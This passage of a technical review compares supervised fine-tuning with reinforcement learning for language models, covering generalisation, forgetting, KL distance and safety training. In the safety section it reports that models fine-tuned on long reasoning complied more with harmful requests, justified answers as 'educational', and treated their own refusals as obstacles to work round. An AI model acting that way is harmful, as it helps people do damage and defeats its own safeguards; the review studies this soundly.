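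They tested RLSR on base models of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, with two datasets of 100,000 examples each. On AlpacaEval, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on one of these datasets had a win rate of 21.0% after SFT, 26.3% after RLSR and 30.7% after SFT followed by RLSR. RLSR with the smaller of two embedding models beat SFT on 9 to 16 of 18 other benchmarks, depending on the model and dataset.

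Many of those wins came from RLSR changing the model less. These are the scores for the same Qwen model trained on the other dataset:

| Test | Base | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 76.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.2 | 72.3 | 74.2 | 72.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.4 | 48.9 | 53.8 | 50.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.7 | 65.2 | 56.7 | 66.5 |

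SFT lowered three of the four scores and raised the fourth, while RLSR left two of them almost unchanged. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 10 times higher for SFT than for RLSR on the Qwen models and 30 times higher on Llama. SFT with a lower learning rate might have reduced the scores less, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Similarity in meaning is also a weak check on correctness, because a solution with one wrong number can closely resemble the right one.

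### What developers keep private

Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) separates models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. DeepSeek and Qwen belong to the first group and Olmo to the second. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between, because the company releases much but not all of the data. Claude and GPT are available only through their developers' interfaces.

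Developers of closed models publish long documents that cover the models' behaviour in more detail than their training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and conduct as an agent. It mentions a "helpful-only variant with reduced safety training", which suggests that Anthropic can adjust safety training separately from the rest. Outsiders would need the data, the rewards and the intermediate checkpoints to work out what each training stage contributed.

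Even when a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders cannot measure what post-training did to it if the base model is unavailable. Alibaba, for example, has released the weights of Qwen3 32B but not those of its base model.

Undisclosed data can also mislead researchers about reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues note that most open research on automatic rewards starts from models whose earlier training data are secret. If those data included the benchmark problems, even a meaningless reward might appear to work as well as a real one. They therefore released a version of Olmo 3 that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and removed training prompts that overlapped with its earlier data. The base model had still been trained on instructions and worked reasoning, which the researchers deliberately included in mid-training, a stage that Lu (2025), in *On-Policy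 Distillation*, places between pretraining and post-training. A model can therefore skip SFT as a separate stage and still have learned from demonstrations.

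## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

Models trained with reinforcement learning usually score higher on unfamiliar inputs than models trained with SFT. The difference depends heavily on the demonstrations and on how long SFT runs. Two studies from 2026 eliminated the difference on reasoning tasks by using better data or more training for SFT.

In this literature, "generalises better" can mean either scoring higher on unfamiliar inputs or having a smaller generalisation gap, which is the drop in score from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones. If model A scores 80 on familiar inputs and 65 on unfamiliar ones, while model B scores 60 and 55, then A does better on unfamiliar inputs, but B has the smaller gap, at 5 points compared with 15. A method that raises both of a model's scores equally improves its answers to unfamiliar inputs without narrowing the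 gap.

### A test with human preferences

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling, all based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. For summarisation, they used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons, then tested the models on new posts and news articles. For instruction following, they tested models that the AlpacaFarm project had trained with human preferences. The tests used new instructions of the same kind, AlpacaEval (a mixture of public instruction sets), and instructions with several linked steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining each choice. GPT-4 judged every answer against a reference answer.

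RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test set, both familiar and unfamiliar. The two methods differed much less in how far their scores fell on unfamiliar data. The drops were about the same on news articles and AlpacaEval, and RLHF's was clearly smaller only on the multi-step instructions, which were the hardest shift. However, when GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, RLHF's win rate over SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions, so the conclusion depends on the measure used.

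Best-of-16 uses the reward model without PPO training, so comparing it with RLHF helps to show where the improvement comes from. It beat RLHF on summaries but lost to it on instructions, so a good reward model can supply much of the benefit without PPO. The reward model also generalised well to news, where it predicted human choices 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% on Reddit posts. Kirk and colleagues infer that best-of-16 did worse on news because the SFT model wrote weaker candidates.

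The result on news depends on GPT-4's judgement. In a small check with 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference for six articles and preferred the SFT summary to the reference for two. Two human raters preferred each model's summaries to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is too small to show that the models were equal, but the human ratings do not support an advantage for RLHF on news. RLHF also used 64,000 comparisons that SFT did not, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the extra data.

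RLHF produced less varied summaries than SFT. The difference in wording and meaning was large among 16 summaries of the same post and smaller between summaries of different posts. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 or 1 reduced variety further and generally lowered quality, although the formula for the optimal policy predicts that a higher β should move the policy back towards the SFT model. This discrepancy may reflect how PPO behaved in these particular runs.

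### A card game and a walk through the city

The slogan in this debate is the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks with checkable answers. In the first, a card game that Jin and colleagues also used, the model must make 24 from four cards. In the second, it must navigate real streets by following written directions. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

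In the first set of tests, the researchers changed a rule and stated the new one in the prompt. In the card game, the jack, queen and king changed value, as in Jin and colleagues' test. In navigation, the model learned to answer with compass directions ("northeast") and then had to use relative ones ("slightly left"). In the second set, the rules stayed the same but the images changed, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. All the models started from the same SFT checkpoint, and the researchers then trained them with either PPO or more SFT, using equal computation for each.

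| Change at test time | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Type of direction, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Type of direction, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Colour of suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The tests with changed rules mainly show that SFT made the model worse. In the card game, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by only about three points and still failed on roughly 85% of hands, whereas SFT lost half or more of the starting accuracy. In navigation with text, further SFT reduced the share of correct steps from 80.8% to almost zero, which suggests that the model kept answering in compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. The gains from reinforcement learning were much larger when only the images changed. The percentages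 for new cities all correspond to whole numbers of routes out of 18 (3 at the start, 14 after reinforcement learning and 2 after SFT), so SFT's loss there may be a single route.

Part of the improvement on images came from better perception. The model recognised the cards more accurately as PPO training went on, but less accurately with more SFT. Chu and colleagues suspect that the SFT loss gives recognition little weight because reasoning tokens outnumber the tokens that name the cards.

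The PPO set-up also let the model revise each answer after a checking program reported whether it was right. Reinforcement learning with ten rounds of checking raised accuracy under the new card values by 6.0 points, compared with only 0.5 points for one round with the same amount of computation. Much of the generalisation in the card game therefore depended on practice at correcting mistakes.

Reinforcement learning needed SFT first. Every PPO run applied directly to the base model failed, because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. But PPO also couldn't restore performance under the new rule when it started from a heavily overtrained SFT checkpoint. Jin and colleagues found that SFT performance peaked early in the same game, so comparing RL with the end of a long SFT run understates how well SFT can do.

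### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test than a toy game in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, which examined whether training on mathematics improves other abilities. They tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred their gains to other tasks more consistently. Those models differed in size, data and starting point, so they also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base. Both methods used the same mathematics problems. SFT trained the model to imitate correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, while GRPO rewarded correct final answers.

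| Test | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

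Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning performed similarly on mathematics and science, and SFT was slightly ahead on planning. Reinforcement learning did far better on tasks that need little reasoning, where SFT fell well below the base model.

Some of that fall is probably due to a change in answer format rather than a loss of ability. HaluEval asks for yes-or-no judgements, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. A score of 2.3% suggests that the responses usually contained no answer that the grading program could use. A model that responds to a yes-or-no question with long mathematical reasoning is still a worse assistant, but this should be easier to fix than lost knowledge.

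Huan and colleagues calculate a transfer index by dividing the average relative change in score on a group of other tasks by the average relative change in mathematics, then multiplying by 100. On tasks that need little reasoning, the index was +29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for SFT. However, a few low starting scores can dominate the index. Nearly 90% of the +29 comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10%. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without the long reasoning, lost less on these tasks than the first SFT model (45% on average, compared with 65%), but its index was −250 because it had gained so little in mathematics.

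The controlled experiment used the same starting model and problems for both methods, but the training still differed in three ways. SFT used another model's responses, used far fewer responses per problem, and was short.

### Longer training and better demonstrations

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested the effect of training length. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the model had improved greatly in mathematics and slightly in programming and science but had become worse at following instructions, much as Huan and colleagues had found.

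They then continued training to eight epochs. Scores on several unrelated tests fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Responses grew longer and then shorter over the same period. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers that kept exploring unproductive paths, but later it reached more correct answers in fewer words. A study that stops after one epoch can therefore measure SFT when its scores are near their lowest.

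Repeating training examples improved SFT results, which is some evidence against the view that SFT mainly memorises. With the number and size of updates held fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples beat one pass through 20,000 on eight of nine benchmarks, and the science score was 59.9% compared with 46.8%. Clear overfitting appeared only with 16 epochs of training at a high learning rate that never declined.

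The content of the demonstrations mattered as much as the length of training. Ren and colleagues compared four datasets of about 20,000 examples, each trained for eight epochs:

| Test | Base | Long reasoning | Same solutions, reasoning removed | Human-written solutions | Number game with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 74.8 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 20.4 | 43.8 |
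| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 38.4 | 53.0 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 61.3 |

The human-written solutions, from a public collection called NuminaMath, covered the same problems as the first dataset but were short and often skipped steps. Training on them made the model worse on all four tests, including mathematics. Researchers have often used this collection to study how SFT generalises, so some of the poor results attributed to SFT may be due to the collection.

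The results in the last column differ most from those of Chu and colleagues. Countdown is another arithmetic game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on it raised the model's science score by nine points, although the game involves no science. The demonstrations included trial and error, checking and backtracking, and Ren and colleagues think the model learned these procedures and used them elsewhere. Chu and colleagues' SFT data had no long reasoning of this kind.

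Long training does not always make SFT generalise, and weaker models benefited less from it. With the same data and schedule, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained little or got worse on every benchmark, and its responses stayed long. The 8-billion-parameter model improved greatly in mathematics but by only two points in programming. InternLM2.5-20B, from a different family, improved in science and programming but ended four points below its base score on IFEval.

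Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems, with the same batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to its reward design. The SFT model also learned from a stronger teacher's solutions, while the GRPO model had to find good solutions itself. The experiments rule out short training and poor demonstrations as explanations for SFT's failures, but they don't control for the teacher's contribution.

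### Giving both methods the same amount of data

GRPO samples many responses to each problem, while SFT usually trains on one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, removed this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and measured transfer by the average score on 12 other reasoning benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised that average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on the other benchmarks.

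They first varied the source of the SFT responses. Training on responses from the model they had already trained with reinforcement learning gave better transfer than training on responses from the stronger Qwen3-14B, presumably because the first model's responses were closer to what the base model would write. A mixture of 70% responses from the reinforcement-learning model and 30% from Qwen3-14B was better still, though not as good as reinforcement learning.

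Next they varied the amount of training data. During reinforcement learning, the model had produced about 39,000 correct responses and 98,000 incorrect ones. SFT with the same number of correct responses came close to reinforcement learning on the other benchmarks. When they added the incorrect responses, SFT matched reinforcement learning, perhaps because a solution with a wrong final answer still contains many sound steps. SFT outperformed reinforcement learning when they used this larger dataset and took 90% of its responses from the model trained with reinforcement learning.

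This is strong evidence against the idea that the SFT loss itself prevents generalisation. It is less useful as practical advice, because a developer has to run reinforcement learning to obtain most of the best dataset. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes improving generalisation through the data, by filtering the SFT examples used to train models that handle images as well as text.

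Answer format also complicates these averages. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, about what guessing would give. Reinforcement learning raised this score to 45.7%, while SFT on single responses from Qwen3-14B lowered it to 1.1%. A model that had only forgotten the material would score higher than 1.1% by guessing, which suggests that answer format caused some of the drop. If reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to give its answer in a form the grader accepts, the gain is weaker evidence of better reasoning. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for about three of the ten points that reinforcement learning added to the average.

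Hou and colleagues propose that a larger dataset helps because it includes rarer ways of solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each response, which produced 138 types, a few common and most rare. Datasets with more responses per problem covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other tests and succeeded with them more often. This correlation doesn't rule out other benefits of extra data.

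They also prove a version of the claim for a very simple network with one attention layer. Each training problem has K correct answers, one for each of K clues in the prompt, and the demonstrations nearly always give the same one. At test time, only one clue appears, so only its answer is correct. For large K, SFT succeeds when that answer made up at least 1/ln K of the demonstrations, but is right no more than half the time when its share was 1/K or less. Reinforcement learning succeeds in every case because its reward is the same for every correct answer, so the network learns them equally.

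That last step fits poorly with what happens in real models. The network in the proof starts out equally likely to give any of the correct answers, whereas a pretrained model is much more likely to give some than others, and rewarding them equally does not even out those probabilities. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers. The theorem explains how SFT can fail on rare methods better than it explains why reinforcement learning would preserve them.

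### When the starting model is too weak

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, found that reinforcement learning has an advantage only under certain conditions. They gave Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters a complete description of ten variables and how they affect one another, and asked for a probability. The questions were of three types:

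- Association: how likely is rain, given that the grass is wet?
- Intervention: how likely is an accident if someone wets the road?
- Counterfactual: the road was wet and there was an accident, so how likely would one have been on a dry road?

The examples here are illustrations, since the actual questions used abstract variables. An answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.01 of the true probabilities.

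When models were tested on the same type of question they were trained on, reinforcement learning beat SFT on association and intervention questions with the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. SFT did better on counterfactual questions at every size, and on all three types with the 3-billion-parameter model. When models were tested on a different type of question, reinforcement learning did better with the two larger models.

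Weak reasoning is a plausible cause of the failures. Before training, the smallest model attempted the calculation but almost never got it right, so working through the steps earned no more reward than guessing. After reinforcement learning, it had largely stopped calculating and just stated an answer. On counterfactual questions, no model attempted the standard method, and hints in the prompt made little difference. In the larger models, reinforcement learning reduced errors in the derivations and encouraged the models to sum out variables more carefully, one or two at a time.

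However, this experiment has a serious confound. In the main comparison, the models trained with reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning, while the SFT models learned to answer immediately. When prompted to reason, the 32-billion-parameter model with no further training beat its SFT version on association and intervention questions. Much of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from reasoning before answering, which SFT can also teach. How the advantage varies with model size and question type is more informative than its magnitude.

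### Safety training

Safety is closer to preference alignment than mathematics is, because an unsafe answer has no single correct alternative. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared the two methods on reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. SFT used three public datasets of safe reasoning. Reinforcement learning used the prompts from one of these, STAR-1, and a general-purpose reward model to score the responses.

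| Model and training | AttaQ (safety) | AIR-Bench (safety) | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 39.6 | 46.5 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
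| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67.6 | 57.0 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7 | 59.8 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2 | 58.3 |

Reinforcement learning had the best safety scores for both models, but the choice of SFT dataset mattered much more than the method. On AttaQ, the best and worst SFT datasets differed by 0.39 for the first model and 0.29 for the second, while reinforcement learning beat SFT on the best dataset by 0.02 and 0.03. Its lead on AIR-Bench was larger, at 0.07 for both models. Jia and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning preserves reasoning better. Their results clearly support this for the two weaker datasets, but the differences from STAR-1 are small, and on GPQA-Diamond the second model did slightly better after SFT.

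The safety tests also have limits. A reward model scored the answers on AttaQ, which may favour a policy trained against another reward model. AIR-Bench measures how often the model refuses risky requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The effect of SFT also depended on how well the data matched the model. Training on the STAR-1 responses, which came from DeepSeek-R1, raised the AttaQ score of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39. It raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02, though Granite started higher. Granite also assigned the STAR-1 responses a lower probability before training. This agrees with Harada and colleagues' finding that SFT works best on text to which the model already assigns a high probability.

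SFT for reasoning can also make a model less safe. When Ren and colleagues trained their models on long mathematical reasoning, the models complied with harmful requests much more often, even though the data contained nothing harmful. The 14-billion-parameter model included some self-justification in 67% of its responses to such requests, such as a claim that the answer was for educational purposes, compared with 31% when it was trained on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6% for the base model. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep trying until it found a way round an obstacle, a habit that helped with science questions, and that it treated its own refusal as an obstacle.

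Of these experiments, only Kirk and colleagues' used human comparisons directly as the training signal for reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues used a ready-made reward model, and the others rewarded answers that a program could check. This limits what the experiments can show about preference alignment, because a checking program is as reliable on unusual solutions as on ordinary ones, while a reward model often isn't. Kirk and colleagues' reward model remained reliable on news articles, but it was still scoring summaries, as it was trained to do.

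## Why does reinforcement learning often forget less?

In most recent comparisons, a model loses less of its earlier ability under reinforcement learning than under SFT. The best-supported explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current responses, but researchers disagree about why that helps and how much of the gap would remain if SFT were tuned more carefully. There are exceptions, such as the alignment tax on InstructGPT, where PPO lowered several scores further than SFT had.

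### Learning against forgetting

A method can avoid forgetting by learning very little, so a fair comparison has to measure both learning and forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of models with each method under different settings and plotted each model's score on the new task against its average score on old ones. They then compared the two methods' Pareto frontiers. A model is on the frontier if no other model trained with the same method does better on the new task without doing worse on the old ones.

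The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. For the language tasks, reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. The SFT solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

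With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks barely changed as the score on the new task rose. With SFT, even small gains in mathematics came with sharp losses on old tasks, while in chemistry and tool use the losses became steep only as the new task's score approached its maximum. Versions of Qwen with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off under SFT.

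### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever training method they used. The best predictor was KL(base‖tuned), measured on prompts from the new task. This is surprising because the measurement uses no information about the old tasks.

They studied it most closely in a toy experiment, which was small enough to run about 500 times per method. A small network first learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and was then trained further on digits alone. In this second stage, any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so many different labellings were fully correct. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

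In the toy experiment, a single curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across all the methods (R² = 0.96). The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%, and the change in the network's internal activations at most 55%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%. The researchers also checked an earlier claim that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights. In their runs, this was a rounding effect that disappeared when they stored the weights at higher precision.

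If forgetting depends on distance from the base model, SFT on the right data should cause little of it. To test this, the researchers calculated, for each digit, the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the base model's. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on data generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. The SFT loss is therefore not harmful in itself.

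### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Suppose the base model gives four responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the second and fourth are correct. Sampling from the model and discarding the wrong answers leaves the second response with a probability of 0.3/0.35 ≈ 0.86 and the fourth with 0.05/0.35 ≈ 0.14. These are the distances from the base model for three policies that are always right:

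| Policy | Response 2 | Response 4 | KL(tuned‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples, filtered | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Response 2 only | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Response 4 only | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

Of all policies that are always right, the filtered distribution is the closest to the base model. For any such policy q, KL(q‖base) equals KL(q‖filtered) − ln 0.35. KL(q‖filtered) is zero only when q is the filtered distribution, so the smallest possible distance is −ln 0.35 ≈ 1.05. SFT on a teacher who always gives response 4 trains the model toward a policy almost three times as far away, although every demonstration is correct.

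When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, each policy-gradient step moves the model toward its current output distribution restricted to correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this step leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(tuned‖base). One condition is that the set of policies the model can represent has a particular mathematical form, and they acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet it.

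The theorem is about KL(tuned‖base), while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(base‖tuned). In the four-response example, KL(base‖tuned) is infinite for every policy that is always right, because such a policy gives the wrong responses zero probability. The mismatch is less serious than it looks because, among policies that leave the same small probability on each wrong response, both directions are smallest when the correct responses keep their original proportions. KL(tuned‖base) was also nearly as good a predictor in the toy experiment, with an R² of 0.93. But if a network can't represent the ideal policy, the closest policy it can represent may depend on the direction, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that KL(base‖tuned) will be small.

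### On-policy data or negative examples?

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in using the model's own responses and in pushing down the bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two features on the chemistry task:

| Method | Source of responses | Pushes down wrong responses? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | Current model | No | Low |
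| SFT | GPT-4o | No | High |
| SimPO | GPT-4o, plus wrong answers from another model | Yes | High |

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm. The 1–0 version gives correct responses a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0, so it amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning with fresh samples at every step. The results suggest that reinforcement learning forgets less because its data is on-policy, not because it uses negative examples. But they come from one task on one small model, and SimPO's wrong answers were not the model's own mistakes.

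Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with more models and tasks. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown number game, and tested each on the other two, on harder mathematics and on safety. SFT used correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points:

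| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
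| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

REINFORCE, which here used raw rewards instead of advantages, usually learned less than GRPO but forgot similarly little. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval.

The training responses don't have to come from the current model at every step. Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of each epoch and ran SFT on the correct ones, which matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run forgot only slightly more than GRPO itself. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) similarly reports that SFT retains more when it trains on responses that simulate those from reinforcement learning.

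Sampling only once, from the starting model, did not prevent forgetting. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's responses and 0.3 after GRPO. In the four-response calculation, filtering the base model's own samples gives the correct policy closest to the base model, but that result depends on training reproducing the whole filtered distribution. Here the model made two passes over at most five responses per prompt, and probably fitted those responses too closely. Its measured KL from the starting model was 39, compared with 4 for GRPO.

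### How well does KL predict forgetting?

Chen and colleagues doubt that KL fully explains forgetting. Across 18 combinations of model, method and task, they found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. Much of this weakness comes from pooling tasks with very different scales, since KL ran from 35 to 1,255 on Countdown and never exceeded 62 on the others. Within each task, the same figures give a correlation of about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

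Those higher figures mainly reflect the gap between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. KL is much less useful for ranking SFT runs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MMLU, SFT on its own samples gave a KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while SFT on the larger model's responses gave a KL of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9 points.

Other results are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset, but often a negative one on a set of biomedical questions, with only six runs in each case. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned preference-trained models on school mathematics. The further the models moved from their starting point, the more their helpfulness and safety rewards fell, though larger models lost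 less. This experiment is closer to preference alignment than most of the evidence because it measures forgetting of the alignment itself.

It also matters which prompts the KL is measured on. *TMS* (2026) proves that if responses are scored between 0 and 1, the average score on a set of prompts can't change by more than the average of √(2 KL(tuned‖base)) on those prompts. A KL of 0.02 on every old-task prompt therefore limits the change in the average old-task score to 0.2. A small KL on new-task prompts gives no such guarantee for old tasks. The link that Shenfeld and colleagues found is an empirical regularity, and they say they can't yet explain its cause.

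In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) used the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and chemistry data to look for the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) responsible for the model's answers. They found 297 in the base model. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept about 68% of these, and the SFT model kept 52%. Reinforcement learning also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities despite a larger KL, so they argue that KL alone does not explain forgetting.

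This is only weak evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues, who measured KL on the new task, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the benchmarks for old abilities. Their reinforcement learning run also started from the SFT model, so it began with whatever changes SFT had made. And because they used chemistry questions to identify the heads, the overlap doesn't show that the heads used for older skills were preserved.

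### Forward and reverse KL

Another explanation starts from the direction of KL that each method minimises. SFT minimises KL(target‖model), while KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises KL(model‖target). The second is called mode-seeking because it can settle on one part of the target and neglect the rest, so on this basis SFT should forget less.

Chen and colleagues simulated the problem with bell curves, using a target with a large peak for old behaviour and a smaller one for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, SFT's direction forgot slightly less, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak, compared with 0.70 for reinforcement learning's direction. When the model began with two peaks, reinforcement learning's direction forgot less. It moved the spare peak to the new task and largely left the old one alone, while SFT's direction took probability from the old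 peak. They argue that real language models are more like the two-peaked case. Even in that case, reinforcement learning began to forget when the new task was far from the spare peak.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) work out a version of this exactly in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. Suppose old and new behaviour don't overlap, and the model gives old behaviour a share s of its probability. If SFT uses only new data, the part of its loss that depends on s is −ln(1 − s). This is 1.39 at s = 0.75, 0.29 at s = 0.25 and zero at s = 0, so training eliminates the old behaviour even though the model could represent both. For reinforcement learning, they use a target that reserves a share a for old behaviour, and the loss is lowest at s = a.

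This result arises because the two methods have different targets here. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that if a fraction a of the SFT data consists of old examples, SFT's optimum is also s = a. If reinforcement learning's target contained only new behaviour, its optimum would be s = 0. The theory therefore gives a good reason to mix old data into SFT, but it doesn't explain why reinforcement learning forgets little with no KL penalty and a reward that doesn't measure performance on old tasks.

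They also study whether the old behaviour is distorted even when it keeps its share. Under reinforcement learning's objective, the pressure to distort it shrinks roughly as e^(−d²/8), where d is the separation between old and new behaviour in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at d = 2 and 0.01 at d = 6. Their model has no prompts, however. In a real language model, the prompt distinguishes a chemistry question from a request for a poem, and learning to handle one damages the other because both depend on the same weights.

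### Selective updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. Forgetting here is the average drop from a task's best score to its final one:

| Measure | Base | SFT | GRPO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the seven tasks | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
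| Forgetting | – | 10.4 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
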